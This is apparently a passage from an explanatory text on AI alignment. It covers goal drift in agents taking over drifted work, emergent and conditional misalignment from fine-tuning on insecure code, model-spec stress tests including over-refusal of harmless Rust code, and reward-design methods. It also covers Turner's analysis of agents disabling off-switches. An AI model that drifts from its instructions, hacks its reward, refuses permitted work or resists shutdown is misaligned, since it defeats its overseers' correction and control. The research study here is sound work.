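Here A is the amount in stocks that match the goal, B is the amount in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. A fully aligned portfolio scores 0, a fully misaligned one scores 1, and one held entirely in cash scores 0.5. Unlike the earlier cumulative score, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects itself.

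Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each one take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still set profit as the goal, but the context contained a long record of purchases that served the rival goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude tended to identify the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. All these takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might produce a different ranking.

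In a second takeover test, GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then failed to switch properly to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks. Some of this may be due to incomplete instructions rather than a change of goal. In the earlier takeover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt explicitly included the fund's existing stocks in the budget.

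A short test of whether agents obey the system prompt would not have predicted which ones inherited drift. Menon and colleagues gave each agent one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly afterwards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it had readily inherited drift. Both versions of Gemini usually followed the user, although the reasoning version had resisted inherited drift better than Qwen3-235B.

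Results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths in the queue pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and Qwen3-235B was the most consistent exception. The drift score measures departure from the instruction rather than harm. It counts every patient moved up the queue for being sicker as an error, although many hospitals would want an agent to do this.

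### Unfamiliar states or ordinary pressure?

An email from an unhappy shareholder is probably a familiar state for a model trained on a large share of the internet's text. The pressure experiments therefore mainly show how a model resolves a conflict that probably appears in many forms in its training data. They would be evidence of an objective shift only if the same model resolved the conflict differently in familiar settings, and neither study compares its simulation with the models' training data.

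The takeovers are better candidates, because long records in which a model appears to have worked against its own instructions for 30 quarters are probably rare in training. In an even stranger test, Menon and colleagues waited until an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original system prompt to say that its goal was low emissions, without telling it that anything had changed. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently kept seeking profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models generally switched. But outsiders can't count how often such contexts came up in training, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity and how much from a habit of continuing whatever the context contains.

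The experiments show that context alone can change which goal an agent serves, even when its parameters and instructions stay the same. Testing an agent only at the start of a job is therefore not enough, especially if it will take over work from a weaker agent. The results are less informative about agents that must balance two legitimate aims, because both studies used pairs of goals with one clearly correct choice at each step. Arike and colleagues also advise against using their version to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

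### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers, such as violent advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

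Betley and colleagues found no similar effect in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They therefore proposed that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the code. They distinguish the result from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal. An assessor who tried to fit a behavioural objective to such a model might therefore not find a coherent one.

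Obvious remedies for misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data, can hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. Only the fish recipes in the training data were harmful, but the data didn't specify whether the model should also be harmful in other contexts involving fish.

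The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string:

| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | 31.2% |
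| GPT-4.1, 90% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. A test without that prompt would have passed a GPT-4o model that gave harmful answers more than 20% of the time when requests looked like code.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, the GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt. In earlier work with similar cues and no corrective training, the rate had been 65%. The model kept some of what it had learned before, like the maze agents whose first goal survived a second stage of training.

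Training on insecure code written for teaching purposes, which had seemed safe, also led to some misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped ordinary questions in wording about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on that code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models. *Inoculation prompting* builds on the same idea by adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, then removing it before use. In one of their tests, the instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and the bad data taught it to answer as Hitler. The persona largely disappeared without a system prompt, but some models returned to it under a prompt that told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

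Two changes reduced the effect of inoculation prompts. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the rate under the original inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on answers that included step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. These were small experiments on deliberately bad data, and none used reinforcement learning. But real training sets come from many suppliers and probably contain some bad examples among many good ones, the condition that hid the problem in these experiments.

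In conditional misalignment, the dangerous request resembles part of the training data and is unfamiliar only in that the tests never covered it. A monitor that flags inputs that look new could therefore miss it. An assessor needs to know what data went into each stage of fine-tuning, because the triggers are otherwise hard to guess.

### Finding gaps in a written specification

A specification made of principles has no numerical features, so the undecided-direction check can't be applied to it directly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, look for disagreement between models instead. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one, a user preparing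 to address a company's board asks for a paragraph that promises a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. The researchers added versions in which the user favoured one value, and ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Zhang and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more, and count 1.5 or above as high. Six scores of 5 and six of 2 would reach that threshold. If only one model differed from the rest, it would have to score 0 when all the others scored 6, or the reverse. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

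Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Comparing five OpenAI models that share one published specification is therefore more informative. If the specification is clear and their answers differ widely, at least one answer should comply. When all five fail to comply, the specification's principles probably contradict each other or are too vague to follow.

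Three models judged compliance by majority vote. All five answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by degree of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest. In some of these cases, the specification's rules contradicted each other. Models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so when a request had both legitimate and dangerous uses, either helping or refusing could break a rule.

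Other scenarios exposed a lack of detail. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Only some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed them all. Training on those judgments would not favour the more useful answer, just as the van's training did not favour one split of the weights over another.

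Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the proportion of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another objected to what it left out. Such disputes show whoever revises the document which phrases need a definition, but they make the failure rates a poor absolute measure of quality.

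Agreement between models doesn't prove that the specification is sound, because models can share a mistake, just as copies of a classifier can. All five OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the specification included an instruction to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A search that kept only disagreements between models would have discarded this conflict between accuracy and openness.

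### Who decides when no rule applies

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation. That month, OpenAI also published reports of its own agents misbehaving. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links the revision to growing scrutiny of how agents pursue their goals.

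OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority in a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds this order fundamentally unchanged. Only the Model Spec itself can issue instructions at the highest level. Users can explicitly override principles at their own level, and guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can displace. The duty to control and communicate side effects has moved from the highest level to one that users can override.

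No benefit to the user makes up for crossing a boundary that OpenAI has set, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough benefit could. But the chain of command ranks the people who give instructions, and it can't settle a conflict between two values when nobody higher in the chain has given a relevant instruction. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict.

For those cases, under the Model Spec, the model should consider what the user would want after learning relevant facts or thinking more carefully. The model may raise a point the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example about comparing job offers. The model may assume that predictable hours matter to a user who has said so before, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct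 it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes another approach to cases that no rule covers. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the Spec's October revision widened the gap, because OpenAI removed sections that asked its models to love humanity and be curious. If a developer relies on character, how a model handles an unforeseen conflict depends more on its trained dispositions and less on the wording of a rule.

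### Judgment or fixed rules

The best argument for judgment is that nobody can write enough rules. The 3,307 values in Zhang and colleagues' list form almost 5.5 million pairs, and a real request may involve more than two values. Rules can also be too blunt. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models refused to write a snippet that used "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" refers to a standard feature, not an attack. A model that applied the safety rule according to its purpose would have written the code.

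But a language model's judgment comes from the same training and context that produced the failures described above. A model may balance two values sensibly in ordinary conversation and differently after 30 quarters of another agent's mistakes, or when a request looks like code. A fixed limit reduces how much such a shift can affect what the agent does. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the Model Spec in which an agent has $4,000 and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. The agent must stay within both limits even if exceeding one would serve the user. An assessor can check whether it did so without knowing how it weighs values, and a payment system can enforce the budget even if the model ignores it.

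Some rules are harder to enforce. In another example that Clubic reports, a user tells the agent to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent must not invent a death in the family. No payment system can detect that lie, so whether the agent follows the rule depends on its training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, according to Infobae.

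It seems sensible to put fixed limits on actions that are hard to undo and that other software can block, and to let the agent use its judgment elsewhere and state its assumptions. That judgment still has to be taught, and Mowshowitz makes a useful criticism of the new document's examples. In many of them, several considerations support the same answer, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. If honesty, care and the user's wishes all favour the same reply, the example fits almost any weighting of the three. A specification, like a training set, therefore needs examples in which different weightings lead to different replies.

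## Writing an objective that allows for its own omissions

Examples can settle only the conflicts their author thought of. A reward with no term for lava gives lava a weight of zero, so an agent that maximises that reward literally will cross lava to save a step. But designers can partly allow for what they left out.

An agent can allow for omissions in its written reward in several ways, all of which can reduce performance when that reward was already correct. It can consider a range of rewards its designer may have meant and guard against the worst of them. It can receive a penalty for changes that are hard to undo, or work within fixed limits. It can also use a person's demonstrations to work out what an unfamiliar object has in common with familiar ones.

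### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually chooses a reward by imagining some situations and checking that it would lead to good behaviour in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) argues that an agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and trust it only as far as the designer checked it.

Let φ(ξ) be the feature totals of a course of action ξ, such as its number of steps and the number of grass cells it crosses. Its reward under weights w is w·φ(ξ). The designer writes weights w̃ with a training environment M in mind, and an agent that acts on w̃ in M produces average feature totals φ̃. If the designer's true weights are w*, the probability that she writes w̃ is

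P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

She is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour she would value. The constant β measures her skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and as β grows she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that her true weights are w:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the written reward, and Z(w) adds up the exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Without Z(w), weights that gave every route a high reward would look probable no matter which reward she wrote.

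Suppose the training map offers a 5-step route across three cells of grass and an 8-step route along dirt, and each step costs 1. The designer could write a reward that sends the robot along either route, and she chooses one that sends it along the dirt. If her true weight on grass is −2 per cell, the dirt route is worth −8 to her and the grass route −11. With β = 1, the probability that she writes the reward she did is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 95%. If she doesn't care about grass, the grass route is worth −5 instead, and the probability is 5%. An agent that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should now be 95% sure that she wants it off the grass.

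The training map has no lava, though, so every route has a lava total of zero, and the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the agent learns nothing about lava from the reward. The lava weight is again an undecided direction, but now the agent has a probability distribution over it.

The main practical difficulty is computing Z(w), which involves solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of alternative rewards. The other treats the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as if it were β demonstrations from an expert, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

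### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Knowing that the lava weight is uncertain doesn't make an agent careful. If it maximises expected reward, it acts exactly as if the average weights were the true ones. To make use of the uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample weights from the distribution and choose the course of action with the best worst case:

ξ* = the course of action that maximises min w·φ(ξ), where the minimum is over the sampled weights.

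Suppose that after training the robot faces a 5-step route that crosses one lava cell and an 8-step route that crosses none. Each step still lowers the reward by 1, and the possible weights on lava are −10, 0 and +10, all equally likely.

| Weight on lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | 5 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −15 | −8 |

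A robot that plans on the average crosses the lava, because that route scores −5 on average and the detour scores −8. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because crossing the lava could score −15. The detour adds three steps, so the worst-case planner chooses it whenever any sampled weight is below −3.

However, the sample has to contain a bad enough weight, and with ten samples there is a 1.7% chance that none of them is −10. If a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, the agent can take the minimum over the whole route or separately at each step. The whole-route version needs a single sample that is bad for both terrains, and ten samples miss this 31% of the time. The step-by-step version can use a different sample for each terrain, so the chance of missing at least one of the worst weights falls to about 3.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version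 substantially more robust, although it is also more pessimistic, since it can combine penalties that no single plausible reward contains.

Worst cases also depend on which option is scored as zero. The table compares each route with staying put, which has no steps and no lava. Suppose the agent instead scores each route relative to the short one. The short route then scores 0 under every weight, while the long route scores 7, −3 or −13. The long route now has the lower worst case, so the same planner, with the same beliefs, takes the short route into the lava. An agent that maximised expected reward would be unaffected, because subtracting the same amount from both routes doesn't change which has the higher average.

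Someone therefore has to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the starting state, the average feature totals from training, and a correction for how much reward each set of weights makes available overall. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. An agent that uses the starting state as its reference tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which suits a delivery robot on a pavement better than a car on a motorway.

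### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, the toy world mentioned earlier, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava and compared the result with that of an agent that took the written reward literally.

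In the easiest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never considered it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In testing, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The designer could have put her weights on either sensor with the same results in training, so the worst-case planner headed for a target that both sensors detected. In both versions, the planner entered lava less often than the literal agent.

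A more realistic version had no lava indicator. Each terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and the designer wanted to give the target a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. When she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, the results were much like those of the easy versions. Rewards that would implicitly penalise lava matched the training behaviour as well as hers did, so the robot avoided lava.

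Both the cautious agent and the literal agent did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier had to give lava one of these wrong labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. It also made it harder for the cautious agent to trace its uncertainty about the reward back to the raw measurements. This is the most important result for people who build real systems, because most robots act on the output of a perception network that has already sorted the world into familiar categories. It would be better to run the inference on the raw measurements, or at least on the output of a classifier that can report unknown terrain.

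The method also fails if no candidate reward comes close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of these values probably can't express what the designer wants, however uncertain the agent is about the weights.

### The pot of gold

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it makes an agent avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. If the strange cell on the short route turns out to be worth +10, the cautious robot gets −8 when it could have had 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose example is a giant pot of gold, accept this and expect that the agent will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

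The example shows how much asking a question could help. If the designer can tell the robot which lava weight is right, it takes the long route when the weight is −10 and the short one otherwise. Its average reward is then (−8 − 5 + 5)/3, or about −2.7. Without asking, a robot that plans with the average weight gets −5 on average, and a cautious one that plans for the worst case gets −8. The cautious robot should therefore accept a delay of up to 5.3 steps to get an answer. This assumes that the designer is available and knows the answer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test such questions. But the reply seems right, because the agent already knows which weight it is unsure of and can ask a specific question.

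### Worst cases without a list of features

Inverse reward design needs a set of candidate rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead start from a *reference policy*, an existing policy whose behaviour serves as the agent's baseline. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the written one across the situations the reference policy visits. The agent then plans for the worst reward that has this correlation.

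The resulting guarantee takes a compact form. Let m be the new policy's average written reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let L be the ratio of how often the new policy and the reference policy take a given action in a given state, and let χ² be the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. The new policy's advantage in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

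r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The quantity under the last root measures how much the policy's behaviour has changed in ways that the written reward doesn't explain. Suppose a policy scores one standard deviation better on the written reward and χ² is 5. If r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.9 − 0.87, just above zero. If r = 0.4, the policy could be worse than the reference by 1.43. An agent that maximises this expression will therefore accept large changes in behaviour only if they raise the written reward a lot, or if the designer is confident in that reward.

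The guarantee no longer holds when the new policy enters a state that the reference policy never visits. No correlation limits the reward there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad, and an exact solution would avoid every unfamiliar state. In practice, a second network has to estimate L. An earlier method called ORPO, which also penalises departures from a reference policy, trained this network too little, and its agents entered states that the reference had never visited. More thorough training reduced this. In two test environments, however, the network detected no such states, and Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

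They compared their method with ORPO on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and language model training. Their policies did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the written reward covered infections, the severity of restrictions and abrupt policy changes, while the true reward also included a political cost with the same weight as infections. A variant that considered only weighted sums of known features was less pessimistic, but it lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained other features.

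The weak point is the choice of r. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it, and they set it between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several values in each environment and keeping the one with the best worst-case score. Since r represents how far the designer trusts her own reward, an assessor should also ask for results at several lower values.

### Penalties for side effects and lost options

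A designer can also penalise the agent for disturbing things the reward doesn't mention. The simplest penalty grows with the difference between the current state and the starting state, but it is the same for sliding a crate aside as for wedging it permanently in a corner. It also applies to changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a penalty on changes in what the agent could still achieve. The designer, or a random number generator, supplies some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could earn for that goal if it took action a in state s. The agent then trains on

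R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing would leave their values at 10 and 8, while shoving a crate into a corner would leave them at 10 and 2. The average change is 3, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.5. If shoving the crate saves one step, and each step reduces the reward by 1, the penalty is larger than the gain, so the agent has a reason to avoid the shortcut even if it doesn't know that anyone cares about crates.

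The argument for this penalty is that designers correct their mistakes. They write a reward, watch what the agent does, and revise the reward. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine in the meantime, the revised reward comes too late. An agent that can still pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the right one once it learns what that is. Turner models this as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay, and proves that the best policy balances expected reward before the correction with the agent's ability to achieve a range of possible objectives afterwards.

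If the correction has a fixed probability p of arriving at each step, the weight on lost ability is p/(1 − p), or about 0.11 when p = 0.1. The weight shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, which makes sense because an agent that nobody will ever correct has no reason to keep its options open for a correction. Turner incorrectly writes that the weight grows without limit in this case.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses because an agent can also preserve its options by preventing anyone from switching it off. Disabling an off-switch leaves the agent more able to pursue almost any goal than it would be after shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The comparison with doing nothing must also look far enough ahead. In Turner's example, the shutdown is at least a step away, and an agent that does nothing now could disable the switch at the next step,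 so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. Comparing it with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with a discount factor γ of 0.996. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction before comparing.

These choices were tested in five small grid worlds, which involved a crate, a moving person, an off-switch, a vase on a conveyor belt and a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in the first three, while the full method avoided it in all five. Another version compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and it failed in the vase world. It rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed, because that reduced the penalty.

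Turner then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game with living patterns that an agent can easily damage. A single auxiliary goal, derived from random exploration, was enough to help. In one of the four tasks, the agent caused 39% as much damage as an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. In another it still caused three quarters as much damage, and in a third it caused 63% as much but earned less reward. The agent stopped moving when λ was large enough.

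The most direct test of the argument about correction gave mixed results. Turner let agents act for ten steps, then switched them to each of 1,000 random objectives. In the crate world, the penalised agent did better than the ordinary one on 78% of them. In the world with the person, it did better on only 49%, and Turner isn't sure why. The benefit seems to depend on whether the thing worth protecting affects many other goals. The method also requires a harmless way to do nothing, which a van lacks when it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour.

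### Limits and priority orders

A *hard constraint* rules out some options before the system maximises reward over the rest, so no gain in speed can make up for breaking it. When the delivery robot met a crowd, cutting through scored 0.2 for distance from people and going round scored 0.9. If the robot must keep its distance score above 0.5, it can't cut through, however its weights change. A minimum weight on safety doesn't guarantee this, as the rain example showed.

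A constraint used only in training offers much less protection. For many limits, a penalty with the right weight would make a policy respect the limit equally well on the training distribution, and both methods produce a fixed policy that may behave differently elsewhere. Constrained reinforcement learning also commonly limits an average. A limit of 0.01 contacts per trip allows an average of one contact per hundred trips, and all the contacts may happen in dense crowds. If crowds are ten times as common after deployment, the same policy could average 0.1. To hold in unfamiliar states, a limit needs software that checks each action against a reliable measurement as the system runs.

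The designer also has to decide what happens when no option is allowed. In a narrow alley full of people, every route may score below 0.5. A weighted sum would still produce a choice, but a constraint alone doesn't determine whether the system should stop, back out or take the least bad route. As Turner points out, listing every constraint is as hard as listing every term of the reward, and a system with only a rule about distance from people could still enter lava.

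A *strict priority order* ranks the aims and compares options on the first, moving to the next aim only to break a tie. This also prevents speed from outweighing safety, but it lets tiny differences decide the choice. If waiting for the crowd to leave scores 0.91 for distance and 0 for speed, a strict order prefers it to going round, which scores 0.9 and 0.5. Measured scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower aims would rarely affect the choice. The usual fix is to treat all scores above a set threshold as equally good. With a distance threshold of 0.8, both options pass and the robot goes round because it is faster.

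Priority orders work well when there are only a few aims, nobody disputes their ranking, and people can state an acceptable level for each. Weights are better for aims that people trade against each other, such as speed and battery use.

### Inferring intent for unfamiliar objects

Knowing what the designer would want is much better than being cautious. *GIFT* tries to infer this from demonstrations. A language model, GPT-4o, receives pairs of robot movements, one that a person preferred and one from a default controller, and describes the goal that explains the difference. For someone who put a paintbrush into a bag, the goal might be "pack art supplies".

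When the robot later encounters new objects, the model matches each one to a training object that would serve the same goal, or marks it as irrelevant. It treats modelling clay as a paintbrush, for example, so the robot applies its original reward without further training. A system that matched objects by appearance would choose a dish scrubber instead, and one that matched them by name would choose a toothbrush. If the goal were "set aside painting supplies", the clay would no longer count as a paintbrush.

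The researchers tested *GIFT* on four simulated tabletop tasks, using more than 50 objects divided into separate training and test sets. They measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. *GIFT* improved on the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. It also favoured the right unseen objects on a physical robot arm.

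*GIFT* can recognise when something unfamiliar is good, whereas a worst-case planner would avoid it. But it has no calibrated measure of confidence and doesn't abstain when it is unsure. A wrong match gives the robot a wrong reward with no warning, and an object marked as irrelevant might be dangerous in a way the demonstrations never showed. The tests also supplied the objects' names, whereas a robot in use would have to identify the objects itself. A natural combination of the two approaches would use the inferred goal when several independent attempts agree on it and worst-case planning when they don't, though the experiments didn't test this.

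### Discounting uncertain rewards

Worst-case planning looks only at the lowest plausible value. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers an action's score in proportion to how uncertain it is. Five value estimators, trained from different starting points, predict the action's long-run reward, and three simulated annotators rate it. At the settings used in the main experiments, the score is

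J = μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ),

where μ is the average prediction, σₘ is the standard deviation of the five predictions and σₕ is that of the three ratings. An action with a predicted value of 10 and a total uncertainty of 2 scores 3.3, so the agent prefers a certain 4.

The test used a ten-by-ten grid with three trap cells. Entering a trap earned the agent 4 points but counted against the true objective, which the agent couldn't see. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent entered traps 4,289.5 times on average, while the discounting agent entered them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. An agent using constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for learning under limits, entered them 4,301 times, which fits the point that a constraint helps only if it covers the hazard. Elsewhere the paper reports 141 and 10 trap visits on a grid of the same size, a similar reduction, so the percentage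 is more dependable than the counts.

Measuring uncertainty reduced trap visits much more when the agent also acted on it. On a smaller grid, an ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits. Adding both kinds of uncertainty estimate without the discount reduced this only to 13.5. With the discount, visits fell to 4 with the estimators alone, 9 with the annotators alone, and about zero with both.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would carry over to a real omission. The experiment had one annotator rate the traps erratically, so the warning appeared where the agent needed it. If every annotator had forgotten about lava, they would have no ratings of it to disagree about. The discounting agent's average reward was only 1.23, against 165.87 for the ordinary agent. Singha attributes this to the reward the agent gave up by avoiding the traps. But walking straight to the goal takes 18 moves and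 would earn about 8 points, so the agent seems to have rarely reached the goal.

The formula has a more basic problem when values are negative, because dividing a negative number by more than 1 brings it closer to zero. In the lava example, the short route averages −5 with a standard deviation of 10, so it scores −5/11, or about −0.5. The long route is certain and scores −8. The discount therefore makes the lava route look better. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values. Adding 20 to both routes would restore the cautious choice, with scores of 1.4 and 12, but the designer would then have to choose how much to add, which is the reference-point problem again.

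### Choosing a method

If the undecided-direction check has found a gap, the designer should decide the trade-off and write it into the reward. This takes less effort and is more predictable than any of these methods, which are for the gaps that remain. Which method to use depends mostly on what the designer has available.

| What is available | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A broad list of features and a record of the training situations | Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | Avoids unfamiliar good things, and depends on the reference point |
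| A policy that already behaves acceptably | Worst case over correlated rewards | Keeps close to the states that policy visits |
| A harmless way to do nothing, and a real prospect of later correction | Penalty for lost options | May protect the wrong things, or stop the agent working |
| A reliable measurement of an outcome that nobody would trade away | Hard constraint, checked during operation | Covers only the listed hazard, and may leave no permitted option |
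| An agreed ranking of a few aims, with a level that is enough for each | Priority order with thresholds | Small errors near a threshold can decide everything |
| Demonstrations, and new objects that play familiar roles | Intent inference, as in *GIFT* | Gives no warning when it matches an object wrongly |
| Several independent estimates of the reward | Discounting by uncertainty | Misses shared mistakes, and backfires on negative values |

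The delivery robot's designer could sensibly start with a hard limit on contact with people and a minimum battery charge for getting home, with ordinary weights on speed and battery use. The designer could add worst-case planning for unfamiliar surfaces, where a detour usually does little harm and a mistake could mean losing the robot. On a rescue mission, where most of the ground is unfamiliar and delay can kill someone, the same planner could leave the robot standing at the edge of the rubble. It would be better in that case to limit the specific harms that people can name, let the robot cross unfamiliar ground, and keep an operator available to answer its questions.

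## Choosing training situations that separate the goals

A policy can fail to learn the right trade-off even when the reward contains it, because it learns only from situations where that trade-off affects the reward. Suppose a maze agent earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to that corner averages 0.99 in training, but scores 0 after deployment if the cheese is never there.

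Learning the right goal would raise the training score by only 0.01, less than many agents lose by getting stuck. An engineer therefore can't tell from an average score of 0.98 whether an agent has the wrong goal or has the right one and sometimes gets stuck. The learning algorithm also gets little reward signal favoring the right goal, because only two or three levels in a batch of 256 have the cheese outside the corner, and an agent that heads for the corner earns nothing in them unless it runs into the cheese by accident.

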